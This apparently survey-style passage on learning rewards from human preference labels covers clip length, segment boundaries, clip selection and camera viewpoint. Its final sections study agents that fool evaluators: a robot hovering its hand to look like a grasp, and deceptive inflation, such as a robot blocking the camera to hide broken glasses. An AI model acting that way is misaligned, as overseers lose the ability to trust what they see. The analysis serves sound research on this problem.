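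*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to environments with too many states to list. It also allows segments of different lengths within a run, though equal lengths give the best guarantee. In its lower limit for thumbs-up feedback, the exponential factor is multiplied by √m, so the product falls and then rises as the run is divided into more segments. With the numbers above, the product is smallest at 50 segments of two steps each and about 10% larger at 100 segments of one step.

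These results are weaker evidence about preference labels, because a comparison depends on the difference between two clips. Two long clips with 50 and 49 points would both get a thumbs up, but under the Bradley–Terry model, the first has only a 73% chance of being preferred. Saturation is a problem for comparisons only when the totals are far apart, because the label then identifies the better clip but gives little information about how much better it is.

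The theory also assumes that people become more certain as the same difference in quality continues for longer. When Assmus and colleagues simulated evaluators for the algorithms that compare whole trajectories, they instead scaled the difference in total reward by the length of the run, so a given difference in average reward produced the same certainty at any length. An evaluator who judges average quality would not saturate on long clips in the way Du and colleagues describe. Neither group tested people to see which assumption is closer to human behaviour.

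### What no fixed length repairs

If evaluators judge a clip only by the rewards inside it, for any fixed clip length there are tasks where their labels don't determine the best policy. Knox and colleagues prove this with a simple example. An agent can fail immediately and lose 10 points, or take a two-step route. If it loses 4 points per step, it loses 8 on the route, which is the better choice. If it loses 6 per step, it loses 12 on the route and should fail immediately.

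Suppose every clip lasts one step and the evaluator never makes an error. Any step along the route beats failing, because losing 4 or 6 points is better than losing 10. The two steps tie with each other. The labels are therefore the same in both cases, and collecting more of them would not distinguish the cases.

Two-step clips would solve this problem by showing the whole route, but Knox and colleagues give a rule for rebuilding the example for any clip length. If clips last n steps, the route must have n + 1. In both versions, the total penalty for n steps must be smaller than the penalty for failing, which is 10. The penalty for the full route must be smaller than 10 in one version and larger in the other, so the penalty per step in the second version must be between 10 / (n + 1) and 10 / n.

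| Clip length | Steps in the route | Cost per step if the route is better | Cost per step if failing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 (8 in total) | 6 (12 in total) |
| 3 | 4 | 2 (8 in total) | 3 (12 in total) |
| 43 | 44 | 0.22 (9.68 in total) | 0.23 (10.12 in total) |

The example becomes more contrived as clips get longer. Any penalty per step between 0 and 10 / n produces the same labels, but failing is the better choice in only 1 / (n + 1) of that range. That is half the range for one-step clips and about 2% for 43-step clips. With long clips, a learning algorithm that picked a penalty at random from the range would rarely pick one that makes failing the better choice. The proof shows that no fixed clip length is safe for every task, but not how often the problem arises in realistic tasks.

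The problem also depends on how evaluators judge. Someone who judged by regret would prefer the first step of the route to failing if the penalty per step were 4, but would prefer failing if it were 6, so even labels on one-step clips would distinguish the two versions. Knox and colleagues prove that error-free regret labels identify the best policies at any clip length, provided the labels cover every possible pair of segments. But to judge by regret, the evaluator would have to know how long the route was, which a one-step clip doesn't show.

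When chance is involved, partial return can fail even if the clip shows the entire run. In the earlier choice between a safe option and a gamble, cutting the prize from 11 points to 9 would make the gamble no longer worth taking, but partial return would still rank the three outcomes in the same order.

### What errors and graded answers add

These examples assume that evaluators never make errors. In the Bradley–Terry model, evaluators choose the worse clip more often when the two are close in value, so the error rate depends on how much better one clip is. In the two-step example, an evaluator would choose a step over failing 99.8% of the time if the penalty per step were 4, and 98.2% of the time if it were 6. With enough labels, a program could distinguish the two penalties. An evaluator could also say directly how much better one clip was.

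People's errors seem to follow roughly this pattern. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people watched pairs of clips and chose the one that better achieved a stated objective, such as making a simulated robot run as fast as possible. Their choices matched the true ranking less often as the difference in reward between the clips shrank.

Estimating magnitudes from rare errors is difficult, though. If 50 evaluators labelled the pair in the example, they would all agree 88% of the time when the penalty per step is 4, and 40% of the time when it is 6. Unanimous labels would therefore be weak evidence of which penalty applies. Occasional carelessness makes the estimate harder still. If evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, 5.2% of labels are wrong with a penalty of 4 and 6.6% with a penalty of 6. A program that used a slightly wrong estimate of carelessness could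 infer the wrong penalty.

Knox and colleagues found no sign of such carelessness in their data. Allowing for a constant rate of random answers did not improve their predictions of people's labels. However, they had already excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or seemed inattentive.

Even if the error rates are known perfectly, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the labels when the clips are equally long, because the labels depend only on differences between clips. In the example, suppose a step loses 7 points instead of 4, and failing loses 13 instead of 10. A step is still 6 points better than failing, so one-step labels have the same error rate as before. But the two-step route now loses 14 points, so failing is the better choice.

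Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which behaviour is best when every run has the same length, but the constant can reverse the objective when the agent can affect how long a run lasts. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry. If a program adds 2 points to every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and should avoid the goal for as long as possible.

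Knox and colleagues encountered this problem with human labels. When they removed the segments in which a run ended before the segment did, the partial return account scored −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. The regret account scored 0.999 on the same data.

Including such segments helps if the program gives zero reward to the time after a run ends. A two-step clip of the agent failing then has a total reward of −10 in the original example and −13 in the shifted one, while two steps of the route total −8 and −14. The preference reverses, so the labels can distinguish the two versions. Knox and colleagues call this fix imperfect, because people may not think of the time after a run as worth nothing. If finishing frees the agent for other useful work, an evaluator may give it credit for finishing early.

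### Evidence from human evaluators

Most of the evidence on clip length comes from proofs and artificial labels. The most informative experiment would show people clips of several lengths cut from the same behaviour, and report how often they agreed, how long they took and how often they answered "can't tell". No such experiment appears to have been published.

Christiano and colleagues come closest to measuring how clip length changes the labels, but they do not report agreement or "can't tell" rates by length. Knox and colleagues let people answer "can't tell" but excluded those answers. Most of their segments were three moves long. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used only three-move segments in their later work on steering evaluators.

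In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips of simulated robots one at a time. Clips of Reacher, a robot arm, lasted 50 steps, which was a complete run. For Hopper, the researchers decided that 50 steps were too few to assess its behaviour adequately and set a limit of 200, because much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder. The appropriate clip length evidently depends on the task.

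Existing methods could supply the missing measurements. *FARPLS* (2024), a system that helps people label videos of robots, compared labelling interfaces by recording how long people took, how consistent their labels were, how confident they felt and how mentally demanding they found the work. The same measures would work for comparing clip lengths. Asking people to predict what the agent would do next would also give an estimate of ν and show whether longer clips make forecasts more accurate.

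Psychological studies of thin slices are not a good guide to how clip length changes goal labels, because they looked at fairly stable qualities, while the evidence about an agent's goal may all appear in a single moment.

When the evaluator is a model, the number of frames it receives matters as well as the length of the clip. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) used a model that processes both images and text. The researchers found that a single frame per segment gave too little detail to represent the agent's behaviour accurately, while 30 frames made each query much slower. After preliminary experiments, they chose the first, middle and last frames. Three frames take less time to process than 30, but they miss anything that begins and ends between two of them, such as a brief collision.

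## Where a segment starts and ends, and which one is shown

Two clips of the same length, cut from the same run a second apart, can receive very different labels. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a car speeds toward a brick wall. An evaluator who counts only events on screen would judge the driving fine if the clip stopped just before the crash, but terrible if it ran one second longer.

### Moving the cut

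Suppose a car loses 100 points for a crash, 5 for a scrape and none for ordinary driving. In the comparison clip, a car is about to hit the wall at the start, escapes with a scrape and drives on. If a scrape was the best result still available, that clip has a partial return of −5, a regret of 0 and a bootstrapped return of −5. The table shows how the speeding car's scores change as its clip ends later, for an evaluator who expects the car to keep going.

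| Where the clip ends | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the car could still stop | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Too late to stop, but before the crash | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| After the crash | −100 | 100 | −100 |

Partial return ranks the speeding car above the scraped one until the clip shows the crash. Regret ranks it lower once the crash is unavoidable, but ranks the two equally if the clip ends while there is still time to brake, because regret is calculated as if the driving were perfect from then on. Bootstrapped return ranks the speeding car lower wherever the clip ends, but only because the evaluator has assumed the crash will happen.

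That forecast depends on things the clip may not show, such as how well the car brakes and what the driver is trying to do. Someone who thought the driver was practising late turns might not expect a crash.

An evaluator watching the car that escapes has to guess what happened before the clip. They need to judge whether a better driver could have avoided the danger, but they can't see who caused it. If the same driver had steered at the wall a second before the clip began, the clip would show only the recovery. An evaluator following Christiano and colleagues' instructions to disregard how the agent got into its situation would then give the driver full credit.

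The regrets of consecutive clips add up to the regret of the whole run, so in principle the mistake is still counted in the clip that contains it. But Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' behaviour, so that clip may have no label.

### Credit for an easy start

Christiano and colleagues generally showed evaluators segments that began in different states, because they did not assume that they could reset the system to a chosen state. They acknowledged that this makes comparisons harder to interpret. An evaluator may prefer a segment because the agent acted well or because it started in a good position.

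Regret corrects fully for the starting position. To test whether people do the same, Knox and colleagues fitted a formula to the labels from their delivery game. It had separate weights for the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. If people judged by regret, the weights would be in the ratio −1 : 1 : 1. The best fit was −0.53 : 1 : 0.94, so people gave nearly full weight to where the van ended up but made only about half the correction for where it began. This formula predicted held-back labels slightly better than regret did, with an average penalty of 0.55 compared with 0.57.

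Suppose two vans each drive perfectly for three moves on plain road, one starting 4 moves from the destination and the other 14. Their regrets are equal. With the fitted weights, an evaluator would prefer the van that started closer about 80% of the time. A program that assumed that preferences depend on regret would have to treat this preference as evidence of a difference in driving quality.

Designers can avoid the problem by comparing segments that start in the same state, an assumption that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make in their formal description of preference data. This is easy in a simulator that can save and reload a state, but difficult with a physical robot.

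### Early endings and the constant-shift problem

A constant added to the reward for every step cancels out when two clips are equally long, but not when whole runs differ in length. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and can reach its goal by a 5-step route or a 50-step one. The totals are −5 and −50. Adding 2 points to every step changes the totals to 5 and 50, so the agent now earns the most by putting off the goal for as long as it can. Labels on equal-length clips fit both reward functions equally well.

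A learning program still has to use some constant. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero. Knox and colleagues note that other papers restrict the range of the predictions or penalise large parameters without discussing the assumptions about the task behind these choices. If rewards average zero and are not all the same, some steps must have a positive reward. An agent that can repeat those steps indefinitely may get more reward by never finishing.

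Christiano and colleagues avoided this danger by removing early endings. When a simulated robot fell over, it received a penalty and the run continued. Atari agents got no signal when they lost a life. The researchers said they did this because endings give away information about the task, which they wanted the agent to learn only from feedback. But the change also made the constant shift harmless, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem partly explains why researchers so often force runs to have a fixed length.

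If a task has an end, designers can include clips in which the run finishes early. In Knox and colleagues' first batch, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the run ended, so no one could tell from the labels whether an extra move was good or bad. The researchers therefore paired each clip that ended with the van finishing its run with a version that started one or two moves later and had blank moves, worth nothing, at the end. On plain road, a three-move clip that reaches the destination earns −1 − 1 + 50 = 48 points, and the version that starts one move later earns −1 + 50 + 0 = 49. If every real move were worth 2 points more, the totals would be 54 and 53, and the three-move clip would be preferred instead.

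This fix depends on people judging by partial return. Someone who judged by regret would call the pair a tie, because the van drives perfectly in both clips. A program based on partial return would then infer that moves carry no penalty. A program based on regret doesn't need the extra clips, since a constant that changes which actions are best also changes the regrets.

### How viewers divide activity

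Viewers also divide behaviour into segments themselves. Most clips in preference learning are what the psychologist Roger Barker called "tesserae", fragments that an investigator creates or selects for scientific purposes. Barker distinguished these from behaviour units, which occur naturally (cited in Newtson, 1977, *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*).

In 1973, Newtson introduced a way to find the natural divisions in behaviour. People watch a video and press a button whenever they think one meaningful action ends and another begins.

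People agree fairly well about where the boundaries are. In *Aging alters neural activity at event boundaries in the hippocampus*, 14 younger adults identified a set of 12 boundaries 82% of the time, and 14 older adults did so 86% of the time. These figures overstate general agreement, because the researchers had chosen the boundaries on which an earlier group agreed most. A broader measure of agreement gave correlations of 0.73 among the younger adults and 0.69 among the older ones.

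Viewers disagree partly about how large a unit should be. Newtson describes a 1963 experiment in which Dickman had people watch a film and then sort cards describing its small actions into larger "happenings". They agreed closely at some points and varied at others, apparently because they were grouping at different levels of a hierarchy of goals and subgoals. One viewer might see someone making tea where another sees them filling a kettle and then fetching a cup. However, *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* reports that the boundaries of large units line up with those of small ones, and that people rate a boundary as stronger when more viewers have marked it.

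Individuals are also fairly consistent in how finely they divide behaviour. Newtson had 57 people divide eight short videos into units twice, five weeks apart. The number of units each person marked in the first session correlated with the number they marked in the second at 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the instructions. People who divided one video finely tended to divide the others finely too.

### Gaps, memory and judgments about people

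To test whether these units affect what people see, Newtson removed between a sixth of a second and half a second of action at several points in 30-second films. Twenty-one viewers pressed a button whenever something seemed to be missing. They noticed far more of the gaps at boundaries than in the middle of units, and longer gaps were easier to notice only at boundaries. Viewers seem to fill in the middle of an action they have already recognised.

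Zacks and colleagues' event segmentation theory offers an explanation of why viewers perceive boundaries between events. As *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity* describes it, viewers keep a mental model of the current event and use it to predict what will happen next. They perceive a boundary when the activity changes and their predictions fail.

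People who place boundaries where the group does also remember the activity better, even after allowing for other cognitive abilities, according to *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events*. *Neural state changes during movie watching relate to episodic memory* cautions that this may be partly because attentive people do well at both marking boundaries and remembering. In an experiment in *Prediction error is out of context*, people correctly remembered which of two things came first 70% of the time if both belonged to the same event, but 58% if a boundary separated them.

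Newtson's 1973 experiments suggested that the size of the units also affects what viewers conclude about a person. Some viewers marked the smallest actions that seemed natural and meaningful, and others marked the largest. Those who marked small actions were more confident in their judgments, drew finer distinctions about the person, and were more likely to attribute the behaviour to the person's character than to the situation. In the second experiment, people watched a video of someone assembling a molecular model, and those whose version included 30 seconds of unexpected behaviour divided the rest of the video more finely.

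Later evidence is mixed. Newtson's explanation was that people take in more information when they divide behaviour finely, and *Memorial consequences of variation in behavior perception* supports this. Viewers who marked small units remembered the most details, followed by those who divided the behaviour naturally and then those who marked large units.

In one of Newtson's later experiments, sixty men watched someone build a structure from construction toys. Those who stood to win $2 if the builder finished in time marked fewer, larger units than those with nothing at stake (an average of 12, compared with 21). But the two groups did not differ in their impressions of the builder or their confidence in those impressions, although the size of the prize did affect their predictions of how well the builder would do at later tasks. The instruction to look for small actions, rather than the number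 of units viewers saw, may have influenced their judgments in 1973.

### Applying this to clips of agents

These experiments used videos of people and did not collect preference labels, so their relevance to agent training is a matter of inference.

Viewers with nothing at stake divided the four-and-a-half-minute construction video into units of about 13 seconds. At that rate, about 15% of two-second clips cut at random would include a boundary, and the rest would show part of an action without its beginning or end. A hopping robot's units are presumably much shorter, but those of a robot arm clearing a table might be similar in length to the builder's.

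If event segmentation theory is right, someone who starts watching in the middle of an action has no model of the event and has to build one before they can predict much. This would fit Christiano and colleagues' observation that people took a while just to understand very short clips. Newtson's experiment with gaps does not establish this, because viewers had seen the start of each film and the action resumed after the gap.

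More speculatively, leaving out a strange moment could change how people see the rest of a clip, since viewers divided behaviour more finely after a surprise. Evaluators who look for small actions might also attribute behaviour more to the agent and less to its surroundings, but this inference is weaker still because the evidence about people is mixed.

Cutting clips at natural boundaries might make them easier to understand, but the choice of boundary could reflect a mistaken belief about the agent's goal. Someone who thinks a CoinRun agent wants the coin might end the clip when the agent touches it. If the agent then keeps running to the end of the level, the clip leaves out the best evidence that the coin was not its goal.

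### Choosing clips for labels

The simplest way to select clips is to draw them at random, which shows common situations often and rare ones rarely. Cutting a run into fixed windows covers all of it if evaluators see every window, but the cuts are still made without regard to what happens in each.

Christiano and colleagues instead looked for comparisons the program was uncertain about. They trained three reward predictors on different samples of the labels, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed evaluators the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. The team called this a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. A program supplied the labels in those tasks, so human error cannot explain the result. Pairs that are hard for the predictors may also be hard for people, which could be a further problem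 with human evaluators. A better method would estimate how much each answer is likely to improve the reward function, but the team left that for future work.

Knox and colleagues chose pairs of segments partly to test their theory of how people judge. From the nearly 30 million possible pairs of three-move segments in their delivery task, they deliberately sampled many on which partial return and regret disagreed. Random selection would probably have included fewer of these informative pairs. But the first batch lacked the pairs needed to learn the penalty for a move under partial return, so pairs selected for one purpose can be poorly suited to another.

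### Choosing moments that reveal an agent's abilities

Other researchers choose clips to help people understand an agent. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed an algorithm that looks for states where the choice of action matters most. It scores the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions, and Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the total reward to expect after taking action a.

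Suppose the delivery van is three moves of plain road from its destination, and its estimates are accurate. Going the right way is worth 48 points and going the wrong way is worth 46, so the importance is 2. The van loses one point on the wasted move and another getting back. If there is a sheep in a neighbouring cell, the worst action is worth −50, so the importance is 98. The algorithm keeps the most important states it finds and shows each one with the moves before and after it.

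To test the method, Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents side by side, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Every summary contained five stretches of play, which were chosen by the algorithm, chosen at random or taken from the start of the agent's play.

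The odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times as high with the algorithm's summaries as with opening moments, and 2.4 times as high as with randomly chosen moments. Opening moments were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Amir and Amir suggest that the best agent took more risks early on, which made people expect it to die soon. Someone who labels only the first seconds of each run could make the same mistake.

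The most important states can all be alike, so Amir and Amir also tested a version that compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. A less important state can then stay if it differs enough from the others. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 5.2 times as high with this version as with random moments. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, the odds were 4.2 times as high as with the original algorithm.

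People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. For the middle and best agents in the first experiment, people chose better with the algorithm's summaries than with random ones but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

A related approach shows people critical states, in which the choice of action matters a great deal. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a study in which people saw critical states from two Pong agents, one trained much more than the other. Seeing these states gave people an appropriate level of trust in the agents' performance. The paper points out that such studies have mainly tested whether people can judge an agent's skill, and it proposes wider criteria for choosing which moments to show.

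Later work has built on HIGHLIGHTS. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines it with a breakdown of the rewards the agent expects, which could help people identify the agent's goal. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in a user study of written summaries.

### Choosing examples that convey a goal

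A moment can be important without revealing the agent's goal. When a CoinRun agent jumps over an enemy, a wrong move would be disastrous whether its goal is the coin or the end of the level. To distinguish the two goals, an evaluator needs a clip in which they require different movements, like the second clip in the earlier example with goals A and B.

One way to find such clips is to model the viewer. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) compares two models of how a viewer predicts what the agent will do elsewhere. In the first, the viewer imitates the actions in the summary, while in the second, the viewer infers a reward function from the examples and predicts the actions that would serve it. The second model can be used to choose examples that convey an objective.

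The choice of model strongly affects how well a viewer can predict the agent's actions. The researchers tested simulated viewers on nine states left out of the summary. When both the summary and the simulated viewer used imitation, the viewer predicted 67% of the agent's actions correctly in a simulation of HIV treatment and 78% in a grid world. When one used imitation and the other used inferred rewards, accuracy fell to 33% and 22%. Examples chosen to reveal a goal may therefore fail if real evaluators reason differently from the model.

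### Unusual moments and typical behaviour

The main objection to showing selected moments is that they misrepresent how the agent usually behaves. Suppose a van is next to a sheep on 2% of its moves and hits the sheep on 10% of those. It has an accident on 0.2% of its moves, but a summary showing only the important moments, when it is next to a sheep, would show an accident in 10% of them. A viewer who took the summary as typical would overestimate the accident rate by a factor of fifty. Amir and Amir noticed that people sometimes justified their choices by pointing to specific events, and recommended that summaries tell viewers how likely such situations are.

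Selected moments can also make agents look too similar. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may act alike in the most important states, so their highlights look the same. The paper instead proposes showing situations in which the two agents would act differently. This makes comparison easier but could exaggerate the contrast, since two agents that act alike 99% of the time would seem to disagree constantly.

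If the importance scores come from the agent itself, a poorly trained agent may give a dangerous situation a low score, and the summary could then omit the moments a person would most want to see. Amir and Amir suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

A sample of unusual moments is clearly biased if designers use preference labels to judge how well an agent usually performs. The bias is less direct if they use the labels to learn a reward function, because someone who prefers passing a sheep to hitting it can say so however rarely the van meets one. But evaluators may carry impressions from one clip to the next. In Dandekar and colleagues' experiment, people who had watched a car crash chose more cautious driving in later clips than those who had watched it drive safely. A set of clips full of close calls might have a similar effect, even if every close call was real.

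## Camera angle, occlusion and playback speed

Evaluators see an agent through a camera, which turns three-dimensional movement into a flat image. The image loses depth, so a hand moving straight toward the lens gets bigger but barely changes position. Solid objects, including the agent's own body, can also block parts of the scene (occlusion). If the camera is in the wrong place, even a well-chosen moment can reveal little about the agent's goal.

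### Legibility in the viewer's image

The basic legibility score assumes an observer who always knows exactly where the robot is. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) replaced this observer with one who sees the scene from a particular place. Their method projects the robot's path and the candidate goals onto the observer's image, then applies the same formula using how efficient the path is in that image. This observer expects motion that looks efficient in the image, whether or not it is efficient in the room.

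In the earlier example with two goals, goal A is at (−3, 4) and goal B is at (3, 4) on a table. The agent goes from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and then straight to B. Suppose a distant camera, level with the table, looks across it from the right. B is then directly in front of A, and the two goals overlap in the image. Progress toward one always looks like equal progress toward the other, so the log-odds stay at zero for the whole run. Raising the camera separates the goals, because A is farther away and then appears higher in the image.

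| Camera position | Distance between the goals in the image | Probability of B after the clip from (0, 2) to (1.5, 3) | Probability of B after the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly above | 6.00 | 94% | 99.8% |
| 30° above the table | 3.00 | 77% | 95% |
| 9° above the table | 0.94 | 55% | 72% |
| Level with the table | 0 | 50% | 50% |

These figures use distance across the image as the cost and ignore perspective. The whole run seen from 9° is weaker evidence of the agent's goal than one short clip seen from above.

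A robot that knows where the observer is can compensate for the viewpoint. Suppose the agent is instead heading for A, the farther goal, and moves from (0, 2) to (−1.5, 3). Seen from 9°, the probability of A is 55%. If the agent also raises its hand by 1 unit on the way, the probability rises to 67%, because A is higher in the image. An observer directly above would not see the lift. Nikolaidis and colleagues' program found the same solution for a side view, a path that bulged upward instead of sideways. This path had the same true cost as the ordinary legible path but was less legible to an all-knowing observer.

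The example also shows that a low camera angle can make height hard to distinguish from distance. From 9°, raising a hand by 1 unit looks the same as moving it 6.3 units farther away.

### When something blocks the view

Nikolaidis and colleagues also worked out what an observer should infer when part of the path is out of sight:

1. Before the robot disappears, the usual formula applies.
2. While the robot is hidden, the observer knows how long it has been gone but not where it is. The model considers every place it could have reached, weights each by how likely an efficient robot would be to get there, and averages over them.
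3. Once the robot reappears, the path it took while hidden has no effect on the probabilities. Only the places where it disappeared and reappeared matter, along with what the observer saw.

The observer's confidence can therefore keep rising while the robot is hidden, if it was last seen heading toward one of the goals. It also follows that exaggerating a movement behind an obstacle is useless, so the program plans a nearly straight path there and exaggerates the visible parts instead.

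The third step is harmless for inferring a destination, but it is a problem for preference labels because an evaluator may also care about what happened on the way. If a robot knocks over a glass behind a box and comes out on the expected side, the observer has no reason to change their mind about its goal or to mark it down.

### Tests of the viewpoint model

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran three online studies. In each, people watched a video that stopped at three points. At each stop, they guessed the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Wrong guesses scored zero and earlier answers counted for more.

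In the first study, people watched a moving dot from above, with a grey area hiding part of its path except for a small window. The program's path passed through the window, while the path for an all-knowing observer missed it. Among the 94 people in the analysis, the program's path scored higher by roughly half a standard deviation (p = 0.010). The two groups' scores were almost identical at the first and last stops, and the gap came at the middle one, as the model had predicted.

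The second study removed the grey area and showed the dot from the side, from a viewpoint 9° above the surface. With 196 people, the path planned for that view again scored higher, but the difference was smaller (p = 0.040). Scores for both paths fell at the last stop, when the dot began to come down. Several people wrote that the dot seemed to be changing goals, presumably because going down looked like coming nearer.

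The third study used a simulated robot arm seen from two angles. People identified the goal only 44% of the time even when the motion suited their view, and 20% when it did not. If there were two objects to choose from, as in the dot studies, guessing would have given 50%, so the view may have led most people to the wrong one. The researchers concluded that for some viewpoints, changing the arm's motion may not be enough.

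Viewpoint also affects how people interpret still images. In *Legible Robot Pointing*, Holladay and Dragan showed 80 people a picture of a robot, seen from its left or right, pointing at one of two objects. The robot used either an efficient pose or one chosen to rule out the other object. People guessed the target, and their confidence counted as positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong. Changing the viewpoint shifted the average score by 3.85 points for the efficient pose but only 0.25 for the clearer one, though the difference between these shifts was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). People also rated the efficient pose as much less natural from the harder viewpoint, even though the robot's arm was in the same position. An evaluator who prefers natural-looking motion could therefore label the same movement differently depending on the camera angle.

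The viewpoint model leaves out some cues that real viewers can use. Nikolaidis and colleagues mention that people use cues in the surroundings to judge depth, and may infer a hidden hand's position from the angle of the arm. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too pessimistic for a realistic scene, though perhaps not for a bare simulation.

Roboticists usually can't choose where people stand, but someone collecting labels from a simulator can put the camera anywhere. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest using their model in reverse to find the clearest viewpoint for a given motion. Using it for labelling would still require a list of candidate goals, because a view that distinguishes a reach for the cup from a reach for the plate might hide the difference between gripping the cup and touching it.

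### The grasp that only looked like one

The best-known failure of this kind appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A simulated robot had the task of grasping objects, but it learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight to an object, which looked like a grasp on screen. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which OpenAI says solved this particular problem.

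The evaluators' labels were reasonable given what they could see. A hand in front of an object can look nearly the same on camera as a hand around it, and the task called for a grasp. In everyday life, a hand that seems to be holding something nearly always is, because people rarely position their hands to suit a camera. But training selects for whatever earns good labels. If hovering in the right place is easier than grasping and looks just as good, the agent will tend to hover, and an image that would normally be good evidence of a grasp is no longer evidence of one.

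The label matched what the image showed but not what had happened. More labels from the same camera would have repeated the mistake, and a longer clip might have too if the hand had stayed in place. A second camera would have revealed the mistake, as would requiring the robot to lift the object, because an object still on the table is hard to mistake for a lifted one.

This behaviour does not show that the robot's goal was to deceive people. OpenAI describes such agents as adopting policies that "trick the evaluators", but the robot could have learned the behaviour without representing an evaluator at all, as long as the reward predictor gave high scores to that position of the hand.

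### A theory of evaluators who see only part of the scene

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the agent passes through a sequence of states, but the evaluator receives only observations of them, such as camera images. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and scores the run by its expected total reward under that belief. The evaluator then chooses between runs with the usual Bradley–Terry probabilities. These beliefs are about what happened during a clip, whereas the false beliefs in Marklund and Van Roy's treasure example were about what would follow it.

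A program that assumes the evaluator saw everything will learn the apparent reward, and the agent will maximise that. For any policy, averaged over its runs,

apparent reward − true reward = overestimation − underestimation

where overestimation is the average amount by which the evaluator scores runs too highly, and underestimation is the average amount by which they score runs too low. (A policy can have some of each.)

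Now compare the policy that looks best with the policy that really is best, and suppose neither is both. The first has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which can only happen if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower. Lang and colleagues name the two possibilities:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the agent more, and the agent looks better as a result.
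- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the agent less, but the agent does worse in reality because it spends effort on making a good impression.

They prove that at least one of these must occur, assuming unlimited labels and that the same state always produces the same observation.

As an example of deceptive inflation, suppose a robot has to put a glass on a shelf. Success is worth 10 points and breaking the glass is worth −10. The robot succeeds 60% of the time and breaks the glass the other 40%. If it works in full view, its true average score and the evaluator's estimate are both 2. If it stands in front of the camera instead, it works more slowly, which loses it 1 point that the evaluator doesn't notice, so its true average is 1. When it succeeds, the evaluator sees the glass on the shelf and gives the robot 10. When it fails, they see an empty shelf and can't tell whether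 the robot broke the glass or never picked it up. If they consider these equally likely and score not trying as 0, they give the robot −5. The apparent average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so training favours blocking the camera. In this example, it would do so unless the evaluator was certain that an empty shelf meant a broken glass.

Overjustification happens when an evaluator is too suspicious of work it can't see. Suppose a robot cleans the inside of a cupboard, out of the camera's view, and the job is worth 10 points. The robot can also hold each clean item up to the camera, which wastes 2 points' worth of time. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 50% chance that unseen cleaning took place, it values the work at 5 points when the robot doesn't show the items and 8 when it does. The robot therefore learns to show them, although cleaning without showing them is better. This would happen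 whenever the evaluator put that chance below 80%. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

The pressure applies even to things the agent can't control. In another of the paper's examples, the policy hides bad luck and gives up some reward to reveal good luck. An evaluator who sees mostly successes might therefore be watching a skilful agent or one that has learned when to stay out of view.

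Lang and colleagues prove that these failures disappear in one unrealistic case, where the evaluator knows exactly what policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly about its consequences. That evaluator could score the agent correctly without watching it, but real evaluators have to learn about the policy from the clips.

### When it helps to model the evaluator's view

A learning program could account for the evaluator's limited view. If its model of the evaluator includes mistaking a hovering hand for a grasp, it can treat a good label for that image as approval of the grasp the evaluator believed was happening.

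This works only if the labels contain enough information. Suppose a grasp and a hovering hand always look identical, the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, and the labels imply that the image is worth 5 points. The grasp could be worth 10 and the hovering hand 0, or the other way round. Even a program with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs can't tell which is right, because the labels depend only on the average. Lang and colleagues call what the labels leave undetermined the ambiguity. They prove that unlimited labels identify the total reward of every run (up to a constant) if and only if there is no ambiguity.

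Evaluators can sometimes resolve this kind of ambiguity even with incomplete observations. A state has the same reward in every run where it occurs, so if it is unclear in some clips, evaluators can learn its reward from others where they have a clearer idea of what happened. A second camera that always shows the difference between grasping and hovering would also resolve the ambiguity.

The program also needs at least an approximate model of the evaluator's beliefs. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. But beliefs vary between people, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated scene. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter for the reward, which seems more practical.

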